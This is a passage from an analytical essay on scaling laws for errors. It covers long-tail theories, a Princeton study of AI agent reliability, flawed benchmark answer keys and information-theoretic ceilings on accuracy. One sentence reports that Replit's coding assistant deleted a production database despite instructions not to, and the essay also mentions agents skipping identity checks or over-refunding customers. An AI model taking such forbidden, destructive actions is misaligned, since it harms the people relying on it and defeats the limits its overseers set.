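The last column may explain why the long-tail view is so persuasive to people who work on these systems. The model learns in the same way throughout, and its error rate stays on the same curve, but the failures look different as accuracy rises. At 90 percent accuracy, an engineer reading through the failures finds one kind that accounts for about one in eight and is well worth fixing. At 99.9 percent, even the most common kind accounts for about one in 600, and the list looks like a collection of accidents. The engineer could reasonably feel that the work had become a different problem.

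Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out this relation between data and error. His learner memorises every case it meets and makes a mistake only on cases it has never seen. If case k has frequency fₖ, the expected error after D examples is the sum over all cases of

fₖ × (1 − fₖ)^D,

which is the chance that the next case is k, multiplied by the chance that k has not come up before. This allows for luck, since some rare cases turn up early and some commoner ones turn up late, but the exponent is still a/(1+a). Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the power laws.

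By the same calculation, Koopman's car, with its 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, would need the same number of miles for each nine of reliability. If their frequencies instead followed a power law with a = 1, each nine would take 100 times as many miles as the one before. The number of miles needed to remove the last errors therefore depends on how unequal the frequencies in the tail are, not just on how long the tail is.

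Hutter also showed that if there are only finitely many cases, the error eventually decays exponentially instead of following a power law. When he used the first 20,469 words of a book as his cases, a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well for a while, and then the error fell faster than the power law predicted. The last errors in a finite tail are therefore easier to remove than the power law suggests, but only with enough data to cover nearly every case in the tail.

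### Do real models learn this way?

Michaud and colleagues extended the idea from memorised cases to skills. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a way of continuing a sequence of numbers. If a model learns quanta in order of usefulness, and their frequencies follow a power law, then the loss also follows a power law. Because each quantum takes up a fixed amount of the network, the exponent for model size is a. The exponent for data is again a/(1+a).

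They first tried this on an artificial task of 500 unrelated puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network had to determine whether three particular binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. On any single puzzle, the network failed completely until it reached a certain size or amount of data, and then succeeded. The average over all the puzzles was close to a smooth power law. So sudden gains on single tasks can average out to a smooth curve, at least in data built to have this structure.

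The pattern was less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a series of open language models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once, and admit that a single gradual process might be the simpler explanation.

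Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that called for similar changes to the network. Given the measured scaling exponent of 0.083, group size should have been proportional to rank to the power −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty that they put at 0.2 or more. This agrees with the prediction, but it is weak evidence because the uncertainty allows scaling exponents from about 0.04 to 0.44. The method also grouped only tokens that the model already got right, so it sampled the common end of the distribution and left out the errors.

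Published exponents are also mixed evidence for the theory. If a is the exponent for model size, the theory predicts an exponent for data of a/(1+a). Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34 for size, which implies 0.25 for data, close to their 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for size, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Their data exponent is higher than their size exponent, and the theory predicts it should be lower.

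Two papers from 2026 generalise the argument. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe learning as a frontier that moves from common patterns to rare ones, with the remaining loss coming from the patterns beyond it. Model size, data and training steps each push the frontier at their own rate, and the scarcest of them determines the loss. If a model must see a pattern several times to learn it, rather than once, it needs more data, but the scaling exponent stays the same. Training steps give a smaller exponent than data, about half as large in their experiments, because rare patterns come up less often and training corrects a smaller share of the error each time they do. Zou and colleagues call scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities of learning from heavy-tailed data". However, they tested the theory only on synthetic data with power-law frequencies they had chosen,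 which confirms their algebra but cannot show that pattern frequencies in natural tasks follow a power law.

Zhao and Ren separate how rare a case is from how much it matters. If the frequency of the kth most common case falls as k^−z and its importance as k^−w, with w above 1, their exponent for how error falls with data is (w − 1)/z. When every mistake counts the same, importance equals frequency, and the formula reduces to a/(1+a), where a = z − 1. Suppose instead that frequency falls as k^−2 but rarer cases do more damage each time, with the hundredth case ten times as harmful as the first. Importance then falls only as k^−1.5, and the exponent drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Cutting the harm tenfold would take 10,000 times the data, while cutting the number of mistakes tenfold would take 100 times. People who worry about accidents and people who track benchmark scores could therefore both be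 right while disagreeing about how fast the same system is improving.

### What could break the curve

The derivation assumes that frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives a reason to expect this by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data. It also suggests that networks learn subtasks gradually and in parallel, which fits the finding that many tokens improved at several model sizes. But Hutter's results for equal frequencies and finite tails show how much the curve depends on the power-law assumption, and nobody has measured the frequencies of the cases that leading models still get wrong.

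Models may also learn in a different order. Michaud and colleagues point out that some skills depend on others, so a model might not handle a common case until it has learned a rare skill. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses data built from several layers of nested rules. On such data, error can stay high until the network has seen enough examples to detect the rules, then fall steeply. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of layers. Developers can also change the order deliberately, as Tesla's engineers did when they used customers' cars to find unusual stop signs. Zou and colleagues suggest that selecting data in this way could improve the exponent itself. If so, the curve describes one way of training, and a developer who trains differently can get lower error than it predicts.

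The derivation also assumes that learning one case barely affects performance on the others. Zou and colleagues state this as a condition that the gradients for different patterns are nearly at right angles. If learning a rare case damaged what a network had learned about common ones, the error could stop falling or even rise. Learning some cases can also help with others. In experiments with handwritten digits by Zhou, Ma and Ge, networks that had learned digits separately could add up combinations they had never seen. A model that generalises like this learns many rare cases at once and should improve faster than the derivation predicts.

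Finally, cases must occur about as often in use as in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data, and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in parallel. That is somewhat reassuring, though these were all ordinary kinds of text and the measure was again next-word loss. Zhao and Ren warn that moving to a new distribution can change both the floor and the slope. In their formula, importance now stands for a case's frequency in use. If rare cases are more common in use than in the training data, w is smaller than z and the error falls more slowly. Cases that never occur in the training data are worse, because a learner like Hutter's would fail on them however much more of the same data it was trained on.

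## The view that reliability is a property separate from ability

The long-tail and smooth-curve views disagree about how the error rate falls, but both focus on explaining that rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University think it leaves out much of what people mean when they call a system reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they imagine an airline's AI agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. If a second agent had the same success rate but always failed on the same requests, the airline could identify those requests and send them to a person. It can't do this with the first agent because it never knows which customer will get the wrong answer.

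In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as how often an AI system fails and reliability as what kind of failures it has. They think better accuracy does not automatically bring better reliability, so developers have to aim at reliability directly.

### What the Princeton group measured

The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, a span they round to 24 months. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

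Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, adding the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. They also gave each call to outside software a 20 percent chance of a fault, such as a time-out, and changed data formats, for instance from 24-hour to 12-hour times. When an agent finished a task, they asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. From all this they calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

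- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take those actions in the same order and cost about the same.
- Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with separate scores for faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. Calibration is high if the agent succeeds about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that it was more confident about a success than about a failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score reflects both, and equals one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.
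- Safety covers how often the agent kept to rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how mild its violations were. Another model, GPT-4o, judged both.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The group left safety out because an average would hide catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks, taken from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. Claude 3 Haiku was the oldest and least accurate model in the study, and GPT-5.5 was one of the newest.

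| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency: same outcome | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Consistency: same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Consistency: same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Consistency: similar cost | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Robustness: faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness: changed formats | 0.94 | 0.94 |
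| Robustness: reworded instructions | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Predictability: calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Predictability: discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Safety: keeping to the rules | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Safety: mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Accuracy more than quadrupled, while overall reliability rose by 0.15. This compares a small early model with a large recent one, so it mixes the effects of size and time, but Rabanser and colleagues describe much the same pattern across all 15 models. They found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. GPT-5.5's reliability is 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to its page on Princeton's *Agent* site. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors, but neither was more reliable.

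Calibration and rule-following improved most clearly, while consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways.

### How learning can lower the consistency score

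The score for getting the same outcome, which the group calls outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. A task that it solves half the time scores 0.

Suppose an agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80. Its outcome consistency is 1. Its successor still solves those 20 every time, and also solves 40 of the others in half of its attempts at each. Accuracy has doubled from 20 to 40 percent, and the new agent does no worse on any task, but its outcome consistency has dropped to 0.6. If it later solves those 40 every time, its outcome consistency will return to 1.

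Before the final version of the study, the group's test environment lacked software for opening Excel spreadsheets, so every agent failed every GAIA task that included one. These tasks still received the maximum score for outcome consistency, because the agents failed them five times out of five.

The real scores follow the same pattern. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an outcome consistency of 0.84 with 12.9 percent accuracy. Two agents with about 33 and 34 percent accuracy have a consistency of 0.58, and the most accurate agent, at 79.2 percent, also has 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues write that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they reliably fail them, but still describe their metrics as independent of accuracy.

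An agent with overall accuracy a has a minimum outcome consistency of (2a − 1)², which occurs when it fails every task equally often. This minimum is 0 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. The maximum is 1, which occurs when the agent always fails the same tasks. Dividing the gap between the actual score and 1 by the gap between the minimum and 1 gives the agent's run-to-run variation as a share of the most that its accuracy allows. This share is 0 percent for an agent with only persistent errors and 100 percent for one that fails every task equally often.

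The table applies this to some of the tested agents. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page and Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible at that accuracy | Variation as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 36% |
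| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 43% |
| Most accurate agent, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 24% |

When the calculation allows for accuracy, GPT-5.2 is clearly more consistent than Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench, although the two look about equal without that adjustment. The same is true of most agents on GAIA, where the four most accurate have 19 to 24 percent of the possible variation and the seven that succeed less than 35 percent of the time have 24 to 47 percent. For outcomes, the finding that weaker models are as consistent as stronger ones is largely a product of the formula.

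GPT-5.5 is an exception that supports the Princeton group's view. It is far more accurate on GAIA than Claude 3 Haiku but varies more from run to run, even after allowing for accuracy. Its sequence of actions is also the least repeatable of all 15 agents on that benchmark, while several less accurate agents take quite repeatable paths. This fits the idea that a more able model has more routes to choose from. The objection to outcome consistency doesn't apply to this evidence about actions. But the experiment may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users change it, so some of the strongest agents may have run with more randomness than the weakest.

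An earlier version of the formula had a different fault. It scored a task 0 unless all five outcomes were identical, so four successes out of five counted the same as two. The old scores are still useful as the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which has these older scores, they range from 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks. The agent with 8 succeeded on 65.4 percent of its attempts, but a customer could rarely count on getting the same result twice. A news item about the older dashboard, AI Productivity's *Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker Shows Accuracy Gains Don't Equal Reliability*, gives a correlation of only 0.02 between consistency and time. That figure predates the corrected formula, which still depends on accuracy.

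### How much of the main finding this explains

The problem with outcome consistency explains very little of the slow rise in overall reliability. Outcome consistency makes up a third of consistency, which makes up a third of reliability, so its weight is one ninth. Its fall from 0.80 to 0.71 between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 lowered the overall score by only 0.01. A perfect outcome consistency of 1 would have raised GPT-5.5's reliability only from 0.84 to 0.87.

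The scale of the scores matters more. Claude 3 Haiku already averaged 0.92 for robustness, so it had little room to improve. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent that solves only one task in six gets a perfect score if it still solves one in six when its tools fail. It is fairer to compare how far each model was from a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the error rate fell from 83 to 29 percent, a 65 percent reduction. The shortfall in reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.16, a 48 percent reduction. Reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than their gains of 15 and 54 percentage points suggest.

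The Brier score distorts the result in the other direction. An agent that always reports full confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise even if it gets no better at predicting its own errors. Between the two models in the table, predictability accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15 rise in overall reliability. The average of consistency and robustness rose only from 0.82 to 0.84. The Princeton group's claim looks stronger without predictability, the part most closely tied to accuracy, than it does in their overall score, although outcome consistency and the ceiling on robustness both hold that average down.

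Accuracy and reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the dashboard's 15 agents, but that alone doesn't show that reliability simply comes with ability. Each additional 10 points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 of reliability, and about three quarters of that rise comes from predictability, which partly measures accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and consistency is lower, at about 0.54. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, had asked the group to check whether their metrics overlapped, and also questioned giving them equal weight. A bank, for instance, would probably care more about a wrong payment than about a variable computing bill.

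Comparing agents with similar accuracy avoids most of these problems. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60, while the agents closest to it in accuracy score 0.76 (at 54.7 percent accuracy) and 0.84 (at 68.5 percent). The formula can't explain differences that large between agents so close in accuracy. In one test by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 came first on single attempts, but Claude Opus 5 came first when all five attempts had to succeed. Consistency evidently varies between models in ways that accuracy alone doesn't predict. Developers may still not need to train for it separately, because it could improve with scaling, though at a different rate from accuracy.

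### The case for three to five nines

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list three ways they could be wrong. The first is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They settled on the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice, and they invited others to propose alternatives.

The second is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. Perhaps people can live with an agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time, even if its errors are unpredictable. They answer that when an agent acts on its own and the stakes are high, accuracy must reach three to five nines (99.9 to 99.999 percent) before reliability becomes "a non-issue". They do not think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Where a person reviews the output, as with many coding assistants, they accept that much lower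 accuracy is enough.

In the full paper, the group also says that the objection is correct only in the limit of perfect accuracy. Their formulas suggest that it begins to apply sooner. At 99 percent accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96, and an agent that always claims certainty has a Brier score of 0.99. Two agents at that level can still differ greatly in the damage they do, but the overall reliability score leaves damage out. The demand for more nines therefore depends mostly on how much damage the rare failures do. Misnaming a folder once in a hundred jobs is a nuisance, but deleting a production database at that rate is a reason not to use the agent. Replit's coding assistant once deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Aviation engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because of the damage such a failure does.

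The standard of three to five nines is a judgement about what high-stakes work needs, and the experiments were too small to test whether an agent meets it. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect run on the 26 τ-bench tasks would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 11 percent on similar tasks, and a perfect run on GAIA would be consistent with one of nearly 2 percent. People typically score a little over 90 percent on GAIA, so an agent could match them and still be two nines short of 99.9 percent, the lower end of the standard.

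Their third doubt is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. Extending the trend as a straight line, they found that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability (one minus the reliability score) to be about as hard as the one before. This applies Karpathy's rule to a different quantity. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, unreliability roughly halved in 25 months. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would take about 16 years to get from 0.16 to 0.001. Two models are too few to establish a rate, and a change in training methods could invalidate both forecasts, but the example shows how much "not on track" depends on the assumed curve.

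### Whether aiming at reliability works

Two parts of reliability, calibration and safety, did improve a great deal. In its *Key Findings*, the Princeton group calls these gains "evidence that intentional optimization works" and suggests that developers have not yet made consistency and discrimination explicit targets. The group is more cautious in the paper, where it notes that it cannot confirm that anyone aimed at calibration or safety, because the companies keep their training methods private.

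Calibration scores can improve without any such aim when an agent gets better at the task, even if it gets no better at judging its own chance of success. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku had a calibration score of 0.33, which is what an agent would get if it always reported about 88 percent confidence and succeeded 20.5 percent of the time. A later agent that reported the same confidence but succeeded 80 percent of the time would score 0.92.

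At least some of the real gains go beyond this. GPT-5.5 has a calibration score of 0.88 on GAIA, while an agent with the same accuracy that always reported full confidence would get 0.63, so GPT-5.5's confidence must have been closer to its actual success rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose confidence on GAIA was consistently too low. Rabanser and colleagues think developers are getting better at reducing overconfidence in the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

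The safety result is harder to interpret. Someone who holds the smooth-curve view could say that safety improved because ability did. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial mistake, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. An agent that gets better at arithmetic and at reading fare rules will make fewer of these mistakes even if nobody trains it to be careful. Skipping an identity check looks more like a failure to follow instructions, but that too could improve as models become generally more able.

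Discrimination gives the Princeton group a better argument, because an agent that always claims certainty scores only 0.5, however accurate it is. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73 for discrimination and GPT-5.5 scored 0.76, although their accuracy differed almost fivefold. The most accurate agent on that benchmark scored 0.57, hardly better than guessing. An airline that used it could not rely on sending the least confident cases to a person, because the agent was nearly as confident about its failures as about its successes.

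## Whether error levels off above zero

When a model's score stops rising at 95 percent, the cause may be the test, the task or the model. If the test's answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model will lose points. If the task omits information needed to determine the answer, even a perfect model would have to guess. Or the model may have a weakness that scaling does not remove. All three can produce the same flat line, but only the last would support the claim that scaling stops removing errors. A line can also look flat while the error is still slowly falling.

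### Wrong answer keys and unclear questions

Researchers have long known that popular tests contain mistakes. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues re-examined ImageNet's labels in 2020, and Aryo Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-check part of MMLU in 2024. Many people came to assume that once a model scores about 95 percent on an old test, its remaining errors come only from wrong labels.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether that was true. They sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks, gave them to several leading models, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Another,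 from a similar set, SVAMP, mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2.

They then counted the mistakes made on the cleaned versions by 24 models, all available by early 2025. The table covers the fourteen text-only benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flawed questions | Share of recorded errors caused by flaws | Models with no real errors (of 24) |
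|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 90% | 19 |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 109 | 9 | 93% | 22 |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 174 | 6 | 89% | 16 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% | 2 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 300 | 27 | 48% | 0 |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| Logical deduction | 200 | 0 | 0% | 12 |
| Object counting | 200 | 9 | 24% | 7 |
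| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% | 3 |
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 72 | 91% | 4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 90 | 82% | 0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 250 | 47 | 77% | 1 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% | 0 |

On eight of the fourteen benchmarks, flaws in the benchmark caused more than half of the recorded errors. The counts of flawed questions are minimums, because the method misses any flawed question on which every model matched the official answer. Vendrow and colleagues write that 5 percent of GSM8K questions are flawed, but their count of 27 in 300 is 9 percent.

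A model can score above 91 percent on a test in which 9 percent of the questions are flawed, so the share of flawed questions alone doesn't determine the highest score a good model can reach. The average model made 10.1 recorded errors on the GSM8K sample and 5.2 on the cleaned version, so it lost marks on only about five of the 27 flawed questions. A model can match the official answer to a flawed question if the intended meaning is easy to guess or if the question was in its training data.

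Some of the real mistakes that remained after the cleaning followed a pattern. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that 4,422 students on buses with 6 seats need exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It did this 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three other models named the first one in more than 85 percent of cases. Some models answered the questions about events correctly, and the bus problem has only one right answer, so flaws in the test or the task don't explain these mistakes.

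Vendrow and colleagues' error counts suggest that scaling closes this gap between what models can do and what they do reliably, although they think it does not seem to. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters made 108 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, and the version with 405 billion parameters made 58. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, made 13 at its high-effort setting, with none on ten of the fifteen benchmarks. Two sizes of one model can't rule out a floor above zero, but the error rate was still falling quickly in a range where people had dismissed the original tests as saturated.

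Physicists have since found even larger flaws in harder tests, using models from 2026. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks, each in their own subfield. For each failure, the experts decided whether the model was wrong, the grading program had rejected a right answer, or the question or official answer was flawed. On three benchmarks of textbook and exam-style problems, they attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading program gave it no marks even though the official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

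After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on single attempts rose from 13 to 95 percent on PRISM-Physics, one of the exam-style tests. It rose from 61 to 87 percent on CMT-Benchmark, a set of advanced problems about solids and other condensed matter, and from 47 to 79 percent on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

These gains have different causes. On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one, so the score rose because the model answered more questions correctly once the questions and answers were fixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, they removed flawed questions instead, leaving 116 of the original 202. On an average attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 95 of the 202 correctly and about 91 of the 116, so its percentage rose almost entirely because questions were removed. The experts had also reviewed only questions that the model failed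 on every attempt in an earlier run, so a flawed question would have stayed in if the model happened to match its official answer. The corrected score is therefore probably slightly too high, but the model still got about a fifth of the 116 questions wrong.

On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, regrading GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score much more than repairing the questions did. The model's published score was 32 percent on 70 challenges. Experts worked out their own solutions to 56 of them and graded the model again before changing any of the questions, and it scored 83 percent. Even if it had failed all 14 of the others, it would have scored 66 percent on the full set. After the experts repaired the questions, it scored 87.5 percent on the 54 they kept.

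Wrong labels in training data can also limit a model's accuracy. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. For years the best systems scored between about 79 and 83 percent on the standard test, and their design seemed to be the reason they did no better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used leading models to relabel the training data, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. All three gained several points, even on test sets that had not been relabelled.

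They also had three lexicographers review suspicious labels in the test, which led them to change 211 labels and remove 56 questions. One of their small models scores 83.6 percent with the original labels, 87.4 percent with other researchers' 2022 corrections, and 90.5 percent with the new ones. The last figure may be too high, because the same AI model helped relabel both the small model's training data and the test. The best leading model now scores 95.6 percent. The old plateau therefore came from wrong test labels, wrong training labels and weaker models, and nobody could have told these causes apart by looking at the scores.

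### Answers that the input does not determine

Some of the remaining 4.4 percent may have no answer that experts would agree on. The three lexicographers' agreement on the hard items was 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WordNet, the dictionary behind the test, divides some meanings so finely that trained readers choose differently. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, the experts agreed more often and the models scored higher. The best model was statistically equivalent to the experts under three of the four ways of merging senses, but significantly worse than they were with the original fine distinctions, so some of the remaining errors were the model's own mistakes.

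Majumdar gives limits that come from the task an exact form. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right answer Y before anyone sees the input X, and let H(Y|X) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling is

R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y),

which is the share of the uncertainty that the input can resolve. Majumdar proves that no model's output can resolve a larger share, whatever its size or design. Everything a model does with a question is a way of processing the input, and processing cannot add information about the answer that the input lacks.

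The reliability ceiling differs from the highest possible score. Suppose an assistant books restaurant tables, and half the customers want lunch and half want dinner. Their messages never say which meal they want, but clues such as the size of the party always make one of the two 90 percent likely. These clues reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the reliability ceiling is 0.53. A model that always picks the likelier meal will be right 90 percent of the time. No larger model could do better on these messages, so a chart of the scores would look as if scaling had stopped working.

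In this case the assistant could simply ask. Majumdar splits the gap between the ceiling and 1 into two parts,

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ.

The resolvable gap, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but the model lacks, such as the meal a customer wants or a patient's test results. Clarifying questions, searches and tools can close it. The subjective gap, δᵤ, remains when the right answer is not fixed, for example when it depends on which of two poems a reader prefers. Majumdar proves that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most δᵣ.

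On fully specified tasks such as arithmetic, both gaps are zero and the ceiling is 1. Many different programs can meet the same specification, but this doesn't lower the ceiling, because any program that works counts as correct. A plateau on such a task must come from the test or the model. The mistakes that models still made on the cleaned GSM8K maths problems therefore come from the models.

Factual questions fit the scheme less well. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as a resolvable gap, but a model can learn a country's capital in training and then answer from the question alone. For facts like this, the limit depends on what the model has learned. Only facts that vary from case to case, such as one patient's blood pressure, have to be in the input.

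To illustrate the theory, Majumdar compares the top scores on different types of published benchmarks. Where the best five models score similarly, the top scores are nearly perfect on maths benchmarks but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. The leading models also score similarly, and far from perfectly, on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC. This fits the theory, but faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern, since official answers are easier to check in maths. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in more than a third of the questions they examined from SQuAD2.0, another question-answering test.

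An experiment with photographs separates the effect of the input from that of the model more clearly. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL3.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, about tiny details in crowded scenes. As they increased the number of visual tokens, the units in which the model receives a picture, accuracy on the original photographs rose from 53 to 84 percent. They then shrank the photographs to 224 pixels on the long side and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail without changing the token counts. With the same increase in tokens, accuracy now rose only from 46 to 53 percent. Someone who had only the blurred pictures could have concluded that the model was close to its limit, even though most of the information it needed was in the originals.

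### Questions that stay wrong at every size

The main experiment by Zhao and colleagues tested whether some errors persist as models get larger. They used 26 open models from five series, all of which accept both pictures and text and have language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of high-resolution pictures, which the researchers resized to several sizes. This produced 19,890 records, each covering one question across all the models in one series.

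In 20.0 percent of the records, the models were right more than 90 percent of the time. In another 49.4 percent, their accuracy was between 20 and 90 percent, and the average probability they gave to the right option rose by 0.239 from the quarter of settings that used the least computation to the quarter that used the most. In the remaining 30.7 percent, accuracy stayed below 20 percent and the probability rose by only 0.014 on average. Many of these records changed by more than that average, with the probability rising by more than 0.05 in 32 percent of them and falling by more than 0.05 in 28 percent.

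The size of the stuck group depends on its definition. Lowering the accuracy cutoff from 20 to 15 percent makes the group 25 percent of records, and raising it to 25 percent makes the group 33 percent. Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which required a low probability for the right option at the highest computation and almost no change along the way. Only 8 to 10 percent of records met it. About a third of the records therefore show continued failure, but far fewer show no response to scaling.

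Wrong answer keys could explain part of this. If the official answer is wrong, a model that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong at every size, and it may give the official answer even less probability as it improves. Zhao and colleagues identified the stuck questions using half of the settings and measured accuracy on them in the other half. The models gave the official answer only 7 to 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. They were therefore systematically choosing other answers, not guessing afresh in each setting. This could happen because something in the picture misled them, because they tended to pick a particular letter, or because the official answer was wrong.

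The series also largely failed on the same questions. About 18 percent of the questions were stuck in all five series, compared with about 0.3 percent if each series had failed on its own random 31 percent. Either something about the questions must cause many of the failures, or the models share a weakness, perhaps from similar training. The analysis assumes the official answers are correct. It would take fairly little work to have people check the several hundred questions that were stuck in every series and find out how many are sound.

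The benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used probably contain some flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues discarded 352 of the 600 yes-or-no questions in their only picture benchmark. One question asked whether a baby had socks on, but the photograph didn't show enough to tell. The figure of 352 overstates the number of flawed questions, because the questions came in pairs and they discarded both if either picture was unclear. Even a much lower rate of flaws in Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks would account for a good part of the 18 percent.

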